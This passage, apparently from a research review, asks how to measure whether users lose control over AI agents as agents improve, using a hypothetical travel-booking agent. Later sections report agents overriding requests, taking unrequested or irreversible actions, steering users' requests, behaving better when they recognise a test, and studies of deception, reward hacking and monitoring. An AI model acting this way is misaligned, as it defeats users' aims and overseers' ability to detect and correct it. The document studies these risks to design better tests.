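6. Repeat the test after participants have watched more runs. If their forecasts have stopped improving, the remaining errors may come from randomness in the agent.

The usual score for a yes-or-no event is

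Brier score = average of (forecast − result)²

skill = 1 − user's Brier score ÷ base-rate forecaster's Brier score

Lower Brier scores are better. A skill score of 1 means perfect forecasts, 0 means forecasts no better than the base rate, and a negative number means worse. Forecasters expect the lowest Brier score when they report the probability they actually believe. For example, if an agent has a 70% chance of success, a forecast of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.30.

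*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces the score to Glenn Brier's work on weather forecasts in 1950, and its division into three parts to Allan Murphy in 1973:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the forecasts and how often the event happened. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate cases with different success rates. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), the score of a forecaster who always predicts the base rate p.

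Suppose users of the travel agent forecast whether they will get the trip they ask for:

| Agent and forecast | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1: always 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Version 2: always 100% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −1 |
| Version 2: 100% for A and B, 0% for C and D | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

Nobody can predict version 1 better than the base rate allows, because its slips are random. How well a user predicts version 2 depends on whether they have worked out its rule. Reporting only the agent's consistency would hide the difference between the last two rows.

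A base rate is easy to beat when tasks vary in difficulty. *Agent psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and Girit, 2026) presents a method for predicting an agent's chance of success on a new coding task from features such as the problem statement and the state of the code. If such a method forecasts better than users who have the same information, that information contains patterns the users could still learn.

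### Evidence from forecasting studies

People already make informal predictions about what an AI system will do well when they decide what to give it. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) presents 19,000 examples of people judging where a language model would succeed after seeing it get other questions right or wrong. People generalized in consistent ways, but the models didn't always perform as they expected. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to give them. The models are old and answered questions instead of acting, but the result shows how a rise in average ability can leave users worse at choosing what to delegate.

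Researchers who study explanations of AI systems run a similar test, called simulatability. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two forms. In forward simulation, someone predicts a model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input and its output, then predict the model's output for a changed input. The counterfactual form is closer to a test of control, since a user who wants a different outcome has to know what the agent would do if given a different request.

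In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants predict what a model will do, see the model's own explanation, and predict again. The improvement shows what the explanation added, and the same design would suit agents. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that such explanations improved predictions of frontier models across seven domains. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no improvement for two Qwen models without special training, and suggests that the tasks may explain the difference. The positive result came from classifying structured data, while the Qwen models were explaining unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Those prompts are closer to the cases an agent's user most needs to foresee.

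In both of those studies, other language models made the predictions. This is cheap, but a model may predict another model's answer without using the explanation, so its score can't replace a person's.

Forecasting an agent's work may not require inside knowledge. In *rTaste* (2026), agents designed small experiments and forecast the results. Their Brier score was 0.192, 20% lower than the 0.240 from forecasting the base rate. A model that read only the source paper and the descriptions of the planned experiments did about as well, and the average forecast of six such models did better, at 0.179. An outsider who reads a clear plan may therefore learn most of what the agent knows about its chances, although a person might learn less from the plan than a model does.

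### Feeling able to predict

Schuff, Adel and Vu's *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) introduces a questionnaire that measures how predictable a system seems to its users. It distinguishes between users' sense that they have seen enough of the system, that it follows a consistent pattern, and that they can tell what it will do.

Researchers interviewed 40 people and wrote 60 candidate statements. Six experts removed or reworded the irrelevant and unclear ones, and another 25 people explained how they understood the rest. This left 12 statements. In the first study, 200 people watched a fictional system sort coloured shapes into two classes, then rated the statements from 1 to 7. The researchers kept six, including "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." Ratings differed between more and less predictable versions of the system, as they should. Scores on the three aspects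 correlated at about 0.9, so a single average is usually enough.

The second study compared how predictable a program felt with how accurately people predicted its output. Another 200 people saw 20 examples of a simple program classifying restaurant reviews as positive or negative, then predicted its output for new sentences. The correlation between the two measures was 0.05. Adding randomness to the program made people's predictions worse but had no detectable effect on how predictable it felt. Showing the program's reasoning as a heatmap instead of a bar chart made the program feel more predictable without improving predictions.

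Schuff and colleagues suggest that people relied on their own reading of each review and mistook this for knowledge of the program. This could easily happen with an agent too, since a user who knows what they would do may assume the agent will do the same. But each noisy version had only 25 participants, and only two of the example sentences appeared more than once, so people had little chance to notice the randomness. People with higher ratings did predict somewhat better in a statistical model that adjusted for trust and other factors. The questionnaire is therefore useful alongside forecasts, particularly for finding users who are confident but wrong.

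### What past behaviour leaves open

Even a user who has always predicted an agent's behaviour correctly may fail when conditions change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove how much an observer can infer about an agent's behaviour in a new setting from its behaviour in an old one. They assume that the agent chooses whatever it expects to be best and correctly understands the effects of its decisions in the old setting. The observer sees the decisions and their results, but not the agent's internal model of the world.

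Their definitions depend on which decisions the observer can rule out:

- The agent is *weakly predictable* in a new setting if at least one decision would be worse than some alternative under every internal model that fits the observations.
- It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every decision except one.

In the paper's example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. In the old setting, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 works for half of them. The system will now treat people who take a second drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The observer has never seen how the other 60% would respond with healthy blood pressure, so treatment 1 may not be the better choice, even though it looks like the obvious one.

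If treatment 1 failed for all of that 60% and treatment 0 always worked, their success rates would be 0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. If the reverse were true, they would be 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 and 0.2. The system might believe either, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. In this simple case, with two treatments and no other information about the patient, the observer can rule one out only if

P(healthy pressure and success with one treatment) + P(healthy pressure and failure with the other) > 1

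Neither probability can exceed the share of patients with healthy blood pressure. If that share is the same under both treatments, it has to be over half, so the new condition must already have been common in the old setting.

Observing the agent in several settings narrows down what it might do. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that something has changed and nobody knows how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any action. These results are worst-case limits on what can be proved from behaviour alone. A forecaster may still predict well on average, and may know more about how the setting works or be able to ask the agent what it plans to do.

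Similarly, the travel agent's user may have learned that version 2 always books trip A for people who ask for trip C. But if A sells out, the user can't tell from the record whether the agent will book B, book C or do nothing.

### Predictable agents and clear aims

Predictability can rise from one version to the next while users get less of what they ask for:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
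| Outcome consistency | 0.16 | 1 |
| Best possible forecast of the booking | 70% correct | 100% correct |
| Requests met | 70% | 50% |

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that an agent can be consistent and calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with its user's.

Foresight is still useful because a user who knows version 2's rule can choose when to use it. With the values used for stop commands (1 for the right trip, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for no booking), users who let version 2 handle every request lose 0.5 on average. If they know the rule and delegate only requests for A and B, they gain 0.5 on average. Knowing version 1's error rate doesn't help in this way, because its errors are equally likely with every request. A predictable override therefore does less harm than an unexpected one, but users who want C or D still can't get those trips from the agent.

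A strong chess engine is the opposite case. An ordinary player can confidently predict that the engine will beat them, but can't foresee its moves. A player who always could would be able to play just as well as the engine. Someone who asks the engine to win a game for them will probably get the win without being able to predict any of its difficult moves. So when a user cares only about the result, a low score for forecasting the agent's actions is weak evidence that the user has lost control.

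Forecasting the result isn't enough to show that the user steers it, either. Suppose a user playing against a child tells the engine to aim for a draw, but it wins anyway. Anyone who knew the engine would have predicted the win, including a user who couldn't prevent it.

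## Which measures register a loss of control as agents improve

Version 2 of the travel agent is more reliable than version 1, but it erodes users' control by overriding half of all requests. When users want each of the four trips equally often, they get the right one 50% of the time, down from 70% with version 1, and asking again doesn't help. The table shows how each figure in the example changes from version 1 to version 2.

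| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests met, all four trips | 70% | 50% | Falls |
| Requests met, trips A and B only | 70% | 100% | Rises |
| User's planning share, judged from the conversation | 100% | 100% | Same |
| User's planning share, judged from the bookings too | 70% | 50% | Falls |
| Sessions with a correction | 30% | 25% | Falls |
| Success that users report | 70% | 75% | Rises |
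| Influence of the request, average over pairs | 0.6 | 0.5 | Falls |
| Influence of the request, largest for any pair | 0.6 | 1 | Rises |
| User's share of the variation in bookings | 32% | 100% | Rises |
| Empowerment, one request | 0.64 bits | 1 bit | Rises |
| Empowerment, up to two requests with checking | at least 1.42 bits | 1 bit | Falls |
| Goal-based power (ζ = 2), one request | 0.97 bits | 1 bit | Rises |
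| Lower limit on goal revelation | 0.64 bits | 0.21 bits | Falls |
| Stop commands obeyed | 100% | 100% | Same |
| Average value if users stop every wrong booking | 0.7 | 0.5 | Falls |
| Refundable bookings | 50% | 50% | Same |
| Right trip in the end, with those refunds | 80.5% | 50% | Falls |
| Outcome consistency | 0.16 | 1 | Rises |
| Best possible forecast of the booking | 70% | 100% | Rises |

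Seven of the 19 figures register the loss. Corrections also fall, but only because users miss half of version 2's substitutions.

Six of the seven measures compare bookings with what the user wanted. The exception is the average influence of the request, which gives a perfect score to an agent that always books the next trip on the list. Goal-based measures have an advantage here, because effective control means being able to bring about the outcome one aims for. Someone who can make only one non-refundable purchase might reasonably prefer the certainty of A or B to a 70% chance of any trip.

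Most of the figures that rise do so because version 2 no longer slips. If its developers had first removed the slips and then added the overrides, empowerment over one request would have risen from 0.64 bits to 2, then fallen to 1. Comparing only the start and the end would show a gain of 0.36 bits and miss the 1-bit loss caused by the overrides. Ordinary improvements can hide overrides in this way, and accuracy rose steadily in Princeton's tests of 15 models, even though reliability barely improved.

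### Five ways to lose control

We can find out what each measure responds to by starting from a faithful agent and changing one thing at a time. The faithful agent books the requested trip every time, buys refundable tickets and does nothing else. Its user reads every approval screen. The table shows how each of five changes affects each measure.

| Measure | Agent overrides C and D | Agent adds actions | Agent shapes the request | User stops reading | Tickets become non-refundable |
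|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned goals reached | Falls | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Users' original aims reached | Falls | Same | Falls | Same | Same |
| Influence of the request on the trip | Falls | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Empowerment over the trip, one request | Falls | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| User's share of the variation | Same | Same or falls | Same | Same | Same |
| Unrequested changes | Rise | Rise | Same | Same | Same |
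| Planted bad requests refused | Same | Same | Same | Falls | Same |
| Stop commands obeyed | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Bookings the user can undo | Same | Same | Same | Same | Falls |
| Users' ratings of control | Fall too little | Fall only if users notice | May rise | Same | Same at first |

If the agent starts overriding requests by booking A for everyone who wants C or D, the average influence of the request falls from 1 to 0.5 and empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1. Empowerment registers the override this time because no gain in reliability offsets it. The user's share of the variation stays at 100%, since the request still determines the booking. If users miss half of the substitutions, the success rate they report falls by 25 percentage points, while the true rate falls by 50.

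**Unrequested actions.** Suppose the agent books every traveller the right trip but also enrols them all in the airline's loyalty scheme without asking. Influence and empowerment don't change, even if the researcher counts enrolment as part of the outcome, because it happens whatever the user requests. If the agent instead enrolled half of its users at random, the outcome's entropy would rise from 2 bits to 3, and the user's share would fall from 100% to 67%. The share would therefore fall with random enrolment but not with universal enrolment, which affects twice as many people. To detect both, a researcher has to compare the final state with what the user authorized.

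Side effects can be much worse in real use. Qu and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which a coding agent erased PocketOS's production database during a migration, along with the backup stored on the same volume. More capable models may not solve the problem, since larger models caused almost as many side effects as smaller ones in Chang and colleagues' rewriting tests. Measuring only how closely the models matched the requested change would have shown a clear improvement in larger models.

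An agent that persuades everyone who wanted trip C or D to ask for trip A meets every request, but only half of its users get the trip they first wanted. Tests that assign goals to participants don't reveal this loss, because a participant told to get trip C will probably keep asking for it. Effective empowerment, which depends on what people actually request, falls from 2 bits to 0.81, but it would fall just as far if tastes had changed in the same way for some other reason.

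Users may even rate the agent more highly, as they did with chat conversations that could distort their judgment. Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training on preferences is likely to correct this. They generated 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering responses, then used a preference model, which predicts which responses are better, to select the highest-scoring ones. Stricter selection had little effect on how often the chosen responses were disempowering. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, but the result gives little reason to expect this kind of influence to disappear as developers train for higher scores.

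If the faithful agent's user starts approving bookings without reading them, nothing goes wrong, because the agent makes no mistakes. The user's approval rate stays at 100%. Of the tests in the table, only a planted bad request would reveal that the user has stopped reading.

With version 1, a user who rejects every wrong booking and asks once more gets the right trip 91% of the time, while one who approves everything gets it 70% of the time. When a user switches from the first approach to the second, rejections of first bookings fall from 30% to zero, so the log looks as if the agent had stopped making errors.

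**Irreversible effects.** If the agent switches to non-refundable tickets, every measure that ends with the booking stays the same. The loss appears only when a user later wants to change the outcome. If one user in ten changes their mind after the booking and can't afford a second ticket, the share who end up with the trip they want falls from 100% to 90%. A stop command given after payment has no effect, even if the agent obeys it at once.

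No measure in the table registers all five losses. Averaging the measures into one index would make detection worse, because a change that greatly worsened one measure's score but left the others the same would barely move the average.

### What else changes between versions

Users bring harder tasks to better agents, so an agent's overall success rate can fall even as it improves. Suppose an old version succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and 80% of its tasks are easy. Its overall success rate is 82%. A new version succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, but 70% of its tasks are hard, so its overall rate is 70.5%. The rate can also rise without the agent improving. If people learn that version 2 never books C or D and stop asking for them, it will meet 100% of requests.

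Sharma and colleagues ran into this problem when they found that disempowerment potential had become more common in rated conversations. The increase was sharpest around June 2025, shortly after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The mix of topics had changed, but rates also rose within the highest-risk topics, so the change in mix can't fully explain the increase. The increase also took several months, whereas a new model's direct effect should appear as soon as people start using it.

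One suggested explanation for a rising share of flagged conversations is that better models may give people less to complain about. Suppose 1,000 people rate their conversations. Researchers flag 20 of these, and another 300 are complaints about basic errors. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100, and the other 200 people don't submit a rating, the total falls to 800. The flagged share then rises from 2% to 2.5%, although there are still only 20 flagged conversations.

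#### Autonomy that people grant

Users also hand over more work on purpose. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes how AI companies delegate their own research to agents. At Anthropic, the share of AI research and development work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The company's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand. People review about 50 of the flagged transcripts, which is roughly one in a million of all transcripts.

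That figure doesn't measure control. Fifty reviews might be enough if the monitors reliably pick out the worst cases, but reviewing 5,000 flagged transcripts wouldn't help if the monitors miss them. Planting known bad transcripts would show how many reach a person. People at these companies also still set the overall direction of research and make the major release decisions. The companies know they are delegating, so by the definition used here they are granting autonomy, provided they can take it back.

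Pistillo and colleagues doubt that people will be able to keep control as agents improve. Agents produce work faster than people can check it, and once agents set research priorities, reviewers may lose track of which goals the agents are pursuing and why. People are also under pressure not to slow agents down, since Claude sessions reportedly spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that having the final say over whether to use an AI's writing doesn't by itself give a person control over the action it leads to.

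Researchers can test whether people could take the autonomy back:

1. Ask the principal what they have allowed the agent to do without approval.
2. Withdraw that permission for a random sample of tasks.
3. Check whether the agent complies, whether the principal catches planted errors and whether the outcomes match the principal's aims.
4. Repeat the test after some months of delegation.

If a team catches 80% of the errors planted in an agent's work in January and 40% in June, the autonomy it granted has become a loss of control, even if nobody has changed the agent. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes something similar for AI companions, asking whether repeated support leaves people more or less capable of acting independently. It suggests a fall in independent attempts as one warning sign, but people may just prefer to delegate, so testing what they can still do is more informative. Not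 every lost skill matters. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars. To control an agent, people need to keep the skills to judge and correct its work.

#### Agents that need fewer instructions

As agents get better at working out what people want, the measured influence of instructions falls, as it did with the agent that reads its user's calendar. Giving such an agent instructions that contradict the calendar shows whether it still defers to its user.

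Researchers should also include cases in which the available information doesn't settle what the user wants. According to *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), frontier models systematically fail to recognise such cases. An agent built on one of these models could take an action the user never authorized and present it as the user's preference. If the calendar shows two weddings on the same day, the agent should ask which one to book for. Booking either trip without asking should count as a failure, even if half of the users happen to get the one they would have chosen.

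#### Agents that recognise a test

A newer agent may be better at recognising an experiment, and may behave differently in one. If version 2 recognised the test in 40% of runs and then booked whatever the user asked for, but met only 50% of requests in the other runs, it would meet 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70% of requests overall. Version 1's rate is also 70%, so the test would show no erosion.

Newer models seem to be better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from both and asked which were which. Each model's score is how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Google's scores rose from 0.76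 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These scores show what models can do when asked directly, not whether they think about it unprompted or change their behaviour. The ratings also depended on which model had produced the real-use transcripts, which accounted for 11.25% of the variation, and every judge rated Claude's transcripts as more like real use. Questions that worked well for one model sometimes worked poorly for another, so a fixed set of questions could make two versions look different when they aren't.

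The trend is weaker among open models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that a tenfold increase in size adds only about 0.07 to the score, while training a model to follow instructions adds between 0.05 and 0.17. Two versions of the same size could therefore differ in how well they recognise a test. Researchers should measure this ability in each version with transcripts from their own study, and make the test sessions as close to real use as they can.

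### A study that could detect erosion

The following design addresses these problems:

1. *Fix the goals.* Use the same goals for both versions. Include some that each version rarely chooses when given a neutral request, and some that contradict the context.
2. *Record people's own aims.* Have a second group bring goals of their own and write them down before they meet the agent.
3. *Assign users to versions at random.* Don't tell them which version they have, and give everyone the same time to practise.
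4. *Repeat the runs.* Restore the same starting state each time, and try every goal several times with each version.
5. *Compare the final state with the aim.* List unrequested changes separately, including any that take options away from other people, since an agent can empower its user at a bystander's expense.
6. *Test the safeguards.* In a small share of sessions, plant a bad approval request, give a stop command or ask the user to undo finished work.

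Random assignment controls for differences between the people who use each version, and the fixed goals control for differences in the tasks they bring. The main practical difficulty is that both versions must be available at the same time. Researchers outside the company may have only a short period before it withdraws the old version, and they would also need to keep the surrounding software and permissions the same.

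#### How many trials it takes

The number of independent trials needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a fall from 70% to 50%,

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.25) ÷ 0.04 ≈ 90

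Detecting a smaller fall, such as from 70% to 65%, would take far more trials, about 1,370 per version. If a study with 90 trials per version finds no significant difference, control may still have fallen, because the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

Trials by the same person aren't fully independent, since someone who writes clear instructions tends to succeed more often with any agent. If each participant does ten tasks and the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, the required number of trials grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The study then needs about 171 trials per version, or 18 people. Repeating one goal has a similar limitation. Ninety failed requests for trip C are strong evidence that version 2 won't book C, but they don't show whether it would book D.

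When an agent overrides only some goals, averaging across goals obscures the override, and testing each goal separately can take many fewer trials. Version 1 meets 70% of requests for trip C and version 2 meets none. Eight requests to each version give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Correcting for testing four goals raises the number to ten per goal, for a total of 40 trials per version, compared with 90 when testing the average.

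### Evidence on capability and control

Nobody appears to have published a study with this design. The available evidence comes from tests of assistants' behaviour, a mathematical model and a review of experiments on dangerous capabilities.

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models for six behaviours that they regard as supporting human agency. For each behaviour, a model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users. Another model graded each reply out of ten, deducting points for each fault. For example, a reply lost four points if it asked clarifying questions but missed the most important unknown.

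More capable models did not consistently score higher. Most older models hardly ever asked clarifying questions, and 12 of the 25 scored below 10%, while GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 62% and 81%. But on keeping social boundaries, such as declining to become the user's romantic partner, Claude 3.5 models scored 89% to 94% and Claude 4 models 12% to 24%. Models that support agency in one way may undermine it in another, so one behaviour is not enough to judge how well a model supports agency overall.

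That fall isn't evidence that users lost control in the sense used here, because a model that agrees to a relationship is doing what its user asked. Sturgeon and colleagues count agreement as a fault because the user may become dependent, which is a reasonable but separate concern.

Their test of "value manipulation" is closer to the problem of overriding. An imaginary user states an odd priority, such as a fondness for palindromes, and must choose between it and an ordinary benefit such as money. The model scores well if it accepts the priority instead of steering the user towards the ordinary benefit. Anthropic's models averaged 25.1%, the lowest of any developer, although they did best overall across the six behaviours. Meta's averaged 56.2%. A useful follow-up would test whether agents that argue with unusual goals also fail to carry them out.

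The benchmark can't measure whether users lose control as agents improve, because the models write a single reply and take no actions. The grading is also uncertain. The grader's agreement with the average human score was 0.583 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Individual people agreed even less with the average of the others, at 0.320. The grader may be doing as well as anyone could, but people evidently have different ideas of what supports their agency.

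#### A model of group decisions

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) considers groups instead of individuals, using a model from social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can together settle a choice, and minimal if losing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human.

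In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, which makes ten possible coalitions. If AI agents replace two members, only one of the ten is entirely human. If they replace a third member, one of the ten has no humans. This illustrates two of the three ways Moon and Boudreaux think people could lose agency: fewer humans take part in decisions, and AI systems gain a say in them.

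The third is agenda control, in which AI systems determine which options people see. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls it the most subtle of the three, because people never learn about the options the system left out. It is also a problem for the design above, because a user who has never heard of trip D can't write it down as an aim. Researchers would therefore have to show some participants the full list of trips and compare their choices with those of people who saw only the agent's list.

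The model can describe version 2, in which the user decides between A and B and the agent alone decides between A and C. But the model contains no data on how agents behave, so someone would first have to run experiments to discover this. The model's end state, complete erosion, also means something different for one user. Moon and Boudreaux define it as a single minimal coalition that decides everything. That would be a disaster for a society, but a user who decides everything their agent does is in full control.

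Boudreaux recommends tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide and how broad the AI's authority is. RAND is also developing "agency audits" for new models. Override rates have the same weakness as counts of corrections, so an audit would also need planted errors.

#### Experiments on loss of control

The October 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues covers 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control. Three of its authors rated whether each study measured what it was supposed to, whether it covered the whole property and whether its results would apply outside the laboratory. They judged six of the properties "weakly plausible", including strategic deception, reward hacking and persuasion. The evidence on autonomous replication conflicted, and the evidence on situational awareness leaned against that property. No study received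 the top rating for applying outside the laboratory.

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, so its conclusion about situational awareness may already be out of date. One of the studies behind the concern found that models could recognise tests, but the reviewers discounted it because the models might have memorised public benchmarks. That distinction hardly matters for a study of user control, because an agent that behaves better during a test is equally misleading whether it remembers the test or works out that it is being tested.

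The review takes the developer's point of view, so it contains little about users. It covers whether developers can still predict and steer a system that seeks power, but not passive loss, where people delegate until they can no longer oversee the work, or delegated control, where a system acts on its estimate of what people would approve of. Four of the five cases above could occur without power-seeking, and the fifth, in which the user stops reading, requires no change in the agent. Uuk and colleagues also point out that a system can be more closely aligned with its developer and less controllable by its user, as when its training leads it to refuse an instruction.

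Scores for individual models have a similar limitation. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) combines a model's misaligned motives, its capacity to do harm and its ability to evade monitoring into one score. A model could score worse because it got better at finding security flaws, even if its users could still get it to do what they wanted. Version 2 of the travel agent could score well, since booking the wrong trip doesn't require dangerous capabilities or any attempt to evade monitoring.
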